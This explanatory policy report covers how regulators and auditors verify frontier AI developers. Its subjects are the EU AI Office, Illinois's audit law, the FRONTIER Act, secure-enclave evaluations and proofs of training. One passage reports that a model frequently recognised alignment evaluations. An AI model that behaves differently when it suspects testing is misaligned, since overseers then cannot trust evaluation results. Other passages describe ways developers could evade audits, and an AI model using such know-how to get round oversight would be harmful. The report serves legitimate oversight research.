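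Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune reported that the Office planned to add 38 people. If all of them joined the safety staff, the Office would have about eight people for each of the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions, and those people have other work. A panel of 60 independent experts can advise the Office and alert it to systemic risks, and the Commission plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models by 2027, according to IAPP. According to Lawfare, Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

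The threat of a fine makes up for some of this, though perhaps less than the maximum suggests. Take a company that has already broken a safety duty and now receives a request about it. If it answers honestly, it pays a fine F. If it lies, it pays nothing unless the Office finds out, which happens with probability q. In that case it pays F for the breach and, say, another F for the false answer. Lying is cheaper on average when

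2qF < F, that is, when q < 1/2

An office that works mainly from the company's own documents may not have an even chance of discovering a careful lie. The Commission could improve the odds by being lenient with companies that own up. If it halved the fine for an honest answer, lying would pay only when q was below 1/4. (The sum leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the possibility of a recall, both of which favour honesty.)

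### Providers outside the EU

Most of the relevant companies are American or Chinese. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting a model on the market there, which gives the Office a contact and a copy of the technical documentation. The provider's computers, logs and staff stay abroad. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes how Brussels waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. This was before August, while access still depended on the company's goodwill.

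The Office can now threaten to close the EU market to a provider that refuses. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that the bigger risk for companies was probably an order to stop using a system until they could prove compliance. Such an order would put the burden of proof on the company, which holds most of the evidence. It would also be effective against a foreign company with few assets in Europe, from which a fine might be hard to collect.

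But carrying out the threat would take the model away from European businesses that had built products on it, and could worsen tensions with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Stan also notes American threats of tariffs. A recall would be even less effective against a model whose weights are free to download, because the Office could order the developer to take the files down but could not retrieve the copies other people had already made.

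## Illinois and the FRONTIER Act: compulsory audits by outside organisations

The EU's AI Office can demand evidence from AI companies but has few staff to examine it. Illinois will instead require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they follow the state's rules and their own safety plans. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by having licensed private organisations judge whether the plans themselves are good enough.

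### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly independent audit.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes most of its structure from SB 53, California's frontier AI law. It uses the same computation and revenue thresholds, and companies above them must likewise publish and follow a safety framework. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the first report, so the public may not see one until well into 2028 or even 2029.

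The auditor checks whether the developer complied with section 10 of the Act, which requires it to follow its framework and publish a report on each new model, and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore has to check whether the company's public claims about that risk are true, as well as whether it kept its promises. The audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents, which is in section 15. A framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor might come across one that the company never reported, but the auditor is not required to look for unreported incidents.

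Auditors can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention access to staff or computer systems, so an auditor who wanted to interview an engineer or test the model would have to argue that this counts as access to materials, and a cautious company might disagree.

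Even so, an audit like this could have helped in the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when outsiders could not see how OpenAI's experts had concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy. An auditor could have read the experts' assessment and checked its date. The auditor would still have had to interpret the framework's ambiguous sentence, and two competent auditors might have read it differently.

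The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It also lists the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest and their methods, and the lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask to see the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too, so the state might not get the parts it most wants to read. The developer must, however, explain each redaction and keep the full text.

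A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who does a poor job.

Illinois does not license auditors. In May, Senate Republican Leader John Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being one, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Legislators then added a requirement that auditors have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with specialists in the safety of frontier models. This probably excludes laypeople, but the developer still decides, in the first instance, who is competent to audit it.

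### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would require a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one. For the biggest companies, it would also require an assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check AI developers.

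| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered, if they have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Question | Did the developer comply with section 10, including its own framework? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
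| Checker | Any competent, independent outsider | Any competent, independent outsider | Licensed IVO |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months, with monitoring in between |

The lower revenue figure matters for young companies. A developer that has spent $3 billion of investors' money and earned $100 million in three years would need the federal audit but not the Illinois one.

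A vague safety plan is easy to follow, a weakness in both SB 53 and SB 315 that the assessment addresses. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and an IVO would then assess whether the company's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it is enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. If a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits but could cause a $1 trillion disaster, it passes only if the probability of the disaster is below 5%, the point at which the expected loss equals the benefits. An IVO that estimates the probability at 2% would pass the model, and one that estimates it at 8% would fail it. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which estimate is right. Oddly,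 the test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the same model were expected to bring $100 billion of benefits, the threshold would rise to 10% and both IVOs would pass it.

An IVO sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, and the government can ask for the full version and the evidence behind it. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. If new information overturns a favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, for example after a critical safety incident. The bill counts any loss of control over a model as such an incident, whereas Illinois, like California, counts only loss of control that causes death or injury. The Under Secretary could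 therefore order another assessment of the developer after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

The bill's powers to act on what an IVO finds are weaker. Its penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, mostly punish procedural failures such as refusing access or missing a report. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order can last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, which the Secretary can renew only on a fresh finding (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). For less urgent problems, the bill offers little beyond whatever corrective action the Under Secretary's future regulations require. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government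 to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to have acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO spotted the problem, recommended an adequate fix and the developer ignored it. Bad verdicts would be hard to expose, however, because catastrophes are rare. If an IVO wrongly passed the model with an 8% chance of disaster, there would be a 92% chance that no disaster followed. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. That leaves an IVO with little to lose besides its licence, but without some protection few organisations would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them.

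The audit requirement could also be delayed, because developers do not have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. The requirement would never take effect if no organisation qualified.

### The bill's prospects

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, with a floor vote possible in December. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary listed SB 315 among the bill's targets. That version could therefore have ended Illinois's audit duty before any company had to comply with it.

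On 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised bill that would now leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without a Republican co-author. The revision would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

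Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, when bills from the old Congress lapse and must be reintroduced. Democratic control may help Trahan. But at a panel on 1 December, neither Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center nor Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

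### California's standards and register

California, by contrast, has enacted two laws about the people who might carry out audits. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed both on the same Wednesday, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) dates that law's enactment to 9 September 2026.

California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, it takes effect on 1 January and requires IVOs to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Working groups under the state's Government Operations Agency will help identify safety standards. An earlier, more ambitious version would have created a commission to write two sets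 of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and another for developers that substantially exceed it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

California's Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The bill places no obligations on developers, which makes it easier to vote for, but it may achieve little in California alone. It could be most useful in Illinois, where a developer that must hire an auditor could choose one from California's register. Registration would be some evidence of an auditor's competence, and Illinois could later require it.

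### How much deception could an audit detect?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of one system, and the highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditor.

Level 1 is roughly the best of what developers already allow. Outside testers work with a system for a limited time and rely on the company for most of their information about it. They can catch honest mistakes, as well as false claims that the model's behaviour contradicts, but they are unlikely to notice a false training log.

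The authors recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more evidence from inside the company, such as internal documents and interviews, which an auditor can compare with one another. If the minutes record that a safety committee approved a release on Tuesday, but two of its members say they first heard of the release on Thursday, the company would have to explain the discrepancy. A few people who coordinated their accounts could still mislead an auditor at this level.

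At level 3 the auditor needs deeper access over a longer period. For example, the auditor could trace a test result back to the machines that produced it instead of accepting the company's copy. A dishonest manager would then have to falsify the original logs as well as the report, probably with help from engineers who might reveal the fraud.

Level 4 is meant to be strong enough for a treaty, so it has to withstand deception by a well-funded, technically skilled organisation. Brundage and colleagues consider it not yet feasible. The auditor would need good reason to believe that the records are complete, that the hardware's reports of its own activity are accurate and that no secret project exists elsewhere. The tools for checking this are still mostly research projects, and companies have no settled way to give outsiders such deep access without endangering their secrets.

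On this scale, the Illinois audit probably falls between levels 1 and 2, depending on whether auditors can talk to staff. The FRONTIER Act's assessment could reach level 2 and perhaps some of level 3, because it provides access to people and systems and includes monitoring between reports. That may be enough for a state that mainly worries about corner-cutting, but it would not satisfy a rival government.

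### Evaluators inside the laboratory, or in government

Besides yearly visits from private auditors, another option is to embed evaluators in the laboratories, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do at their companies in September 2026. Developers would find it much harder to prepare for an inspection if the inspector were there every day. An evaluator who sits near the safety team can also hear about an abandoned test or a hurried approval that would not appear in the documents for a yearly audit.

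Inspectors who work on site can grow too close to the people they inspect, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors on from nuclear power plants after some years. Its inspectors also have legal authority, whereas a company that admits evaluators under a pledge can decide what they see and what they may publish, and can ask them to leave. Evaluations under such a pledge would provide much stronger evidence if a statute set those terms and the evaluators reported to someone other than the company.

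A company has less influence over government testers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (*AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing or approval, so developers can decline to give access.

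Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This is a fair point about weapons, because a tester who cannot read classified material on biological or cyber weapons may not know which of a model's answers are worrying. In November, Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

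But a month with a model before release would not show CAISI whether the company's safety committee ever met, or what happened to the safeguards three months after launch. A regulator would still need auditors or embedded evaluators to check those things.

### New York City's audit law for hiring software

No frontier developer has yet gone through a compulsory yearly audit, but New York City has required some employers to have their hiring tools audited since July 2023. The requirement, Local Law 144, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer has to publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

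*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined how employers responded in the law's first months. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The researchers could not tell whether the missing audits meant widespread violations. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition. The researchers call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported that the tools selected disadvantaged groups at more than 80% of the rate of the most-selected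 group, a threshold commonly used as a rule of thumb in discrimination cases. That may be because employers with worse results found reasons not to publish.

The New York State Comptroller's Office later audited the city department that enforces the law (*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, 2025). The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. One reason may be that complaints got lost, since 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the right place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

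Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Its compute and revenue thresholds leave much less room for argument than "substantially assists", and they cover a handful of companies instead of thousands. From January 2027 large frontier developers must also register with the state, which will publish a list of them, so anyone will be able to see whose audit report is missing. A developer could still understate its training compute to stay off the list, but lying about a specific figure is riskier than interpreting a vague definition in its own favour.

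The Comptroller's findings are more worrying for Illinois. The city's reviewers missed most of what other officials, relying mainly on public documents, found at the same companies. A frontier AI audit will be far harder to understand than a page of selection rates, and the Illinois agency that receives it is also responsible for responding to disasters such as tornadoes and floods.

### Who pays, and what counts as passing?

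The most familiar objection to private audits is that the client pays the auditor. Fiefia told the December panel that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the audit's findings, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. These rules stop the crudest arrangements, but an auditor still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. With so few developers to audit, losing one client could mean losing a large part of its business.

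The FRONTIER Act adds a licence that a lenient IVO could lose and a yearly report by Congress's auditors on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. It still lets each developer choose its IVO. Competition between verifiers could improve their methods, as Fathom suggests, but developers are the customers, and some will look for a lenient verifier. A simple remedy is to let the regulator assign the auditor. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, and the legislature could collect audit fees the same way, so that no auditor owed its job to the company it was checking.

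At the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, raised a different problem. He said lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit measures and against which standards. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, but frontier AI has few such standards. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks it is a strength that the FRONTIER Act doesn't write technical standards into law, because best practices will change. Each applicant for an IVO licence would instead propose its own tests and methods for the Under Secretary to approve. This is probably the best anyone can do for now, though it means two developers could pass quite different examinations and both call themselves verified.

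Tests are also limited as proof because a model may recognise them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An auditor can rely less on staged tests by examining logs of how the model behaved in ordinary use. This requires access to systems, which the FRONTIER Act grants but the Illinois Act does not clearly grant.

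Logs are useful only if the company kept them honestly at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made as events happen and truly independent verification, oversight under the FRONTIER Act begins too late. An auditor who asks in December about a decision made in March may receive a memo written in November. Cryptographic commitments offer an inexpensive partial remedy. If developers had to send the regulator a commitment to their safety records every week, anyone who wanted to falsify the March records would have to do it in March, before knowing what the company would need to hide in December.

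## Evaluations run inside secure hardware: the pilot by Anthropic, OpenMined and the UK AI Security Institute

An auditor who has read all of a developer's records still has to test the model. During the test, the developer wants to keep its weights secret and the auditor wants to keep its questions secret, while a regulator wants a score that both accept as genuine.

The usual arrangement favours the developer, because its servers receive the evaluator's questions in plain text through an API and the evaluator must rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that questions can leak into training data by accident even under a strict contract. They cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of 31 models.

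One solution is for a host that both sides trust to run the tests. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme in which developers submit models, data owners submit tests and NIST runs the tests on the models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. But a developer has to be willing to give its model to the US government. A secure enclave, a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation from the machine's owner, could replace the host.

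### How remote attestation works

An enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the company that runs the computer cannot read it. An evaluator in another country still needs some way to tell a real enclave from an ordinary computer imitating one. Remote attestation provides it, through a message signed by the chip stating which program it is running. Based on the account by Trask and colleagues, an evaluation goes roughly like this:

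1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software for the test. From its source code, each works out the hash (the digital fingerprint) that the finished software should have.
3. As the enclave starts up, it takes a hash of each layer of software before running it.
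4. The chip signs these hashes, along with a new encryption key for this session and a random number that the checking party has just supplied. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old message as a new one.
5. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expected. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
6. The developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can open them.
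7. The enclave runs the test, releases a signed score and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The signature identifies the program but does not show that the program is harmless. A chip would also sign the hash of a program that copied every question to the developer. Somebody therefore has to read the code, which is a problem when the code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its code, while a separate tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list would include operations such as adding two arrays of numbers, but nothing that can send data out of the enclave.

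### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, piloted an evaluation inside secure hardware with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Both sides used public stand-ins for confidential material, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of its own models. The Institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of a confidential test.

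Each organisation kept its asset on its own server and provided a fake version in the same format. A researcher could write the evaluation code using the fakes, without access to the real model or questions. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and they could check the enclave's attestation for themselves. Their servers sent the encrypted model and questions to the enclave, which ran on Microsoft's cloud and used an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip. The enclave ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

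With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the enclave also produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved.

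The pilot showed that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and have hardware enforce the agreement. It did not establish whether the hardware could protect anything valuable, because the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally hide, and nobody tried to break in. The test also ran on only one AI chip. In a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model, a problem the team left for later research.

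Harack nevertheless concluded that companies and oversight bodies could apply the pilot's approach at scale today. That is generous for a trial with five rows of public data. OpenMined is more modest in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, and concedes that the pilot missed its central milestone of two organisations protecting their actual secrets.

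### A trial with real secrets

OpenMined reached that milestone in 2026 with Google DeepMind, which announced the results in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from a reserve set that belongs to the benchmark organisation MLCommons and that no model had ever processed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own questions.

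AVERI had to accept some compromises. It could not inspect all the code that handled its questions, because Gemini runs on proprietary software that the team could not replace within the project. The agreed list of operations did not cover that software either. Google also owned the cloud that hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.

This matters because an enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Here the cloud company, Google, was also the developer being tested, so it had a possible motive to look at the questions and controlled some of the machinery meant to stop it. There is no sign that Google looked, but AVERI relied on Google's good faith more than the term "double-blind" suggests. An enclave on another company's cloud, with AVERI checking the chip's signature itself, would have been more convincing.

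### Attestable Audits

Regulators and customers usually take no part in a test but may want to rely on the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for them. The auditor first agrees the test with the regulator. An enclave then runs the test and signs a statement containing the model's hash, the test's hash and the score, which it publishes in a public log. Anyone can confirm that this model got this score on this test without seeing the model or the test.

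The team built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with freely available weights. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of articles) and ToxicChat (messages that might provoke a toxic reply). Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors with limited memory, so the team compressed the model from 16 bits per weight to 4.

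| | Compressed model, in enclave | Compressed model, no enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (similarity to a reference, higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical summary was 38 tokens long. At 1.84 tokens per second, 500 such summaries take nearly three hours, not counting the time to process the articles. Each token cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost on an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and the enclave roughly doubled the price.

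Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, over 90 times as many as the Llama model. It ran in an enclave spanning eight NVIDIA H200 chips. In normal use, the enclave slowed the model by 6.7%. With tools attached that read the model's internal activity, the slowdown was about 33%, because those tools make the main processor send the GPU far more separate instructions, and encryption delays that traffic. Even a 33% slowdown is acceptable for an audit. McCann-Sayles and Verma work with Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in the result.

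Besides protecting secrets, enclaves could appeal to evaluators by letting them read a model's internal activity. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, meaning they can question a model but not look inside it, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Developers might allow more access if the weights never left an enclave.

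### Is the tested model the one customers use?

When a model passes a test in an enclave, the certificate covers only the model that was tested. Customers see only a model's answers, so they can't tell whether the developer released that same model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists substitutes a provider could use, including a smaller model, a compressed version or a version with extra training. The provider might make the switch to save money or by mistake.

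Compression shows why this matters. In the Attestable Audits design, an enclave can compress a model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. A developer could then test the small version and sell the large one. The statement proves where the small model came from, but it doesn't prove that the two behave alike, and in the prototype's own results they differed by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU. (The two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once, which may explain part of the gap.)

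The hash ties the certificate to one exact model, but somebody still has to check that the servers are running that model. Schnabl and colleagues automate this check by running the public service inside enclaves too. Each enclave downloads the certificate from the log, loads the model, computes its hash and shuts down if it doesn't match the one in the certificate. Every answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. A customer who receives a dangerous answer could take that statement to the regulator as proof that an audited model produced it.

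However, a hash of the weights isn't enough, because the rest of the system can change. For example, a model might pass a test on biological weapons only because a separate filter blocks its worst answers. If the developer later removes the filter, the hash stays the same. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that the attestation also cover the filters, the settings that control how the model picks its words, the serving code and the time.

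Companies already sell parts of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains how customers can check an enclave before sending it any data. But the quality of the attested software varies. *Is private inference real yet?*, a May 2026 review of such services, gave several of them poor ratings. In one case the approved software itself left the operator a way to log in, so a customer could have verified every signature and still been exposed.

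Attested serving would also inconvenience developers. Any change to the model or its filters produces a new hash, so a company that updates its product every week would need a new certificate every week. A regulator could allow a shorter test for minor changes, but someone would have to decide which changes are minor. Outsiders, however, would see at once when an audit had gone out of date.

Checks that don't need the provider's help are weaker. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a statistical test that compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. With about ten samples per prompt, it detected a typical alteration roughly three times in four. But outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model. *CertClaim* (2026) found that existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers after an authorised change or miss models derived from the one claimed. *Trusting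 What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the provider records intermediate results for each answer and the customer recomputes selected parts in an enclave. The main service can then run on ordinary servers, but the provider has to cooperate.

None of these methods covers a model that the developer runs only for its own staff, on servers that no customer ever contacts.

### What the parties still have to trust

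An enclave replaces some of the trust in the developer with trust in the chip maker. Anyone who obtained the maker's certification keys could produce a false attestation that passed every check. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed, so the parties can't inspect them. Trask and colleagues find this tolerable partly because every customer gets the same version, which makes it hard to target one of them. That seems reasonable for a commercial audit, since a chip maker that forged results would risk a very large business to help one client.

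Physical security is a bigger worry, because the developer may own the building that houses the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to defeat physical attackers. But according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's own white paper on the H100 says the chip does not protect against "sophisticated physical attacks". Encryption should stop a technician who copies the memory, but it may not stop a well-equipped laboratory that has the chip for weeks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also notes that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves, including some that reveal secrets through a chip's timing or power use. Manufacturers issue fixes, and a verifier can reject chips with outdated software, but these measures don't protect against weaknesses that nobody has published.

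One precaution is to run the same test on enclaves from several makers and accept the score only if all of them agree. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes results more trustworthy but secrets less safe. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each maker's enclave, independently of the others. With three makers, the chance of being able to forge all three results is

0.05³ = 0.0125%

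while the chance of being able to steal the model or the questions from at least one is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A regulator that mainly fears cheating might like these odds, but a developer that mainly fears theft would not.

The parties also have to trust the test. The signature is just as valid for an easy test as for a hard one, and an enclave can't stop a model from recognising a test. Because the questions are kept secret from the developer, it can't argue that they were unfair if its model fails. Having the regulator approve the test in advance helps with that.

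Developers could also report only their best result. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. A public log would expose this if the enclave had to publish every score.

### Could rival states accept the same chips?

All the enclaves in these tests used hardware from American companies, which would matter a great deal in an agreement between the United States and China. If an American developer used such a chip to prove something to the Chinese government, Chinese officials would have to consider whether the US government could order the manufacturer to sign a false attestation. If a Chinese developer used the same chip to prove something to the US government, the Americans would worry that a state laboratory had tampered with it while it was in China, and the Chinese would worry that it was leaking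 their model.

Harack thinks today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but says it might be "foolhardy" to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break them. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that enclave evaluations under such agreements were one to four years away and warned that they could need new chips. Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find.

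Publishing the chip's design would help ease fears of a hidden back door. Baker and colleagues call for open, heavily vetted designs for the security features, and a way to scan a finished chip to confirm that its layout matches the design. They list both as unsolved research problems, and chipmakers would then have to build any new design into the leading AI chips.

Harack suggests relying less on the chips in each country's own data centres. The prover would run its computations at home, on hardware that produces cryptographic commitments to them. Later it would take the data to a neutral data centre that both states oversee. There, the commitments would show whether the data was the original, and an agreed program would run the test. Two states could guard and inspect one small site much more thoroughly than thousands of chips in each other's territory. But the commitments would still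 come from the prover's own building, so the verifier would need at least one device there that it trusted to record what the chips had done.

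## Proving how a model was trained: re-running saved steps and zero-knowledge proofs

A secure enclave can show how a finished model scores on a test, but many rules concern how the developer trained it. SB 53 sets its threshold in training FLOP, for example, and a treaty might ban certain biological sequences from the training data. Under such rules, a developer would have to show that it trained the model on the declared data, with no more than the declared amount of computation. It could let the verifier repeat parts of the training and compare the results, or supply a cryptographic proof that it carried out the training as described.

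### Snapshots and training records

Researchers first used re-running in 2021, to settle who had trained a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, turned it into a way of enforcing rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind published in 2022.) The proposal works in this order:

1. Each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, or a hash of them. A large model spans many chips, so each snapshot holds only a piece of it.
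2. The developer keeps a training record, or "transcript". This contains the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, known as checkpoints. The developer commits to the record so that it cannot rewrite it later.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs.
4. For each snapshot they find, the developer has to produce the record of the run it came from.
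5. The verifier picks random stretches of that record. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each stretch, repeats the training on the declared data and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

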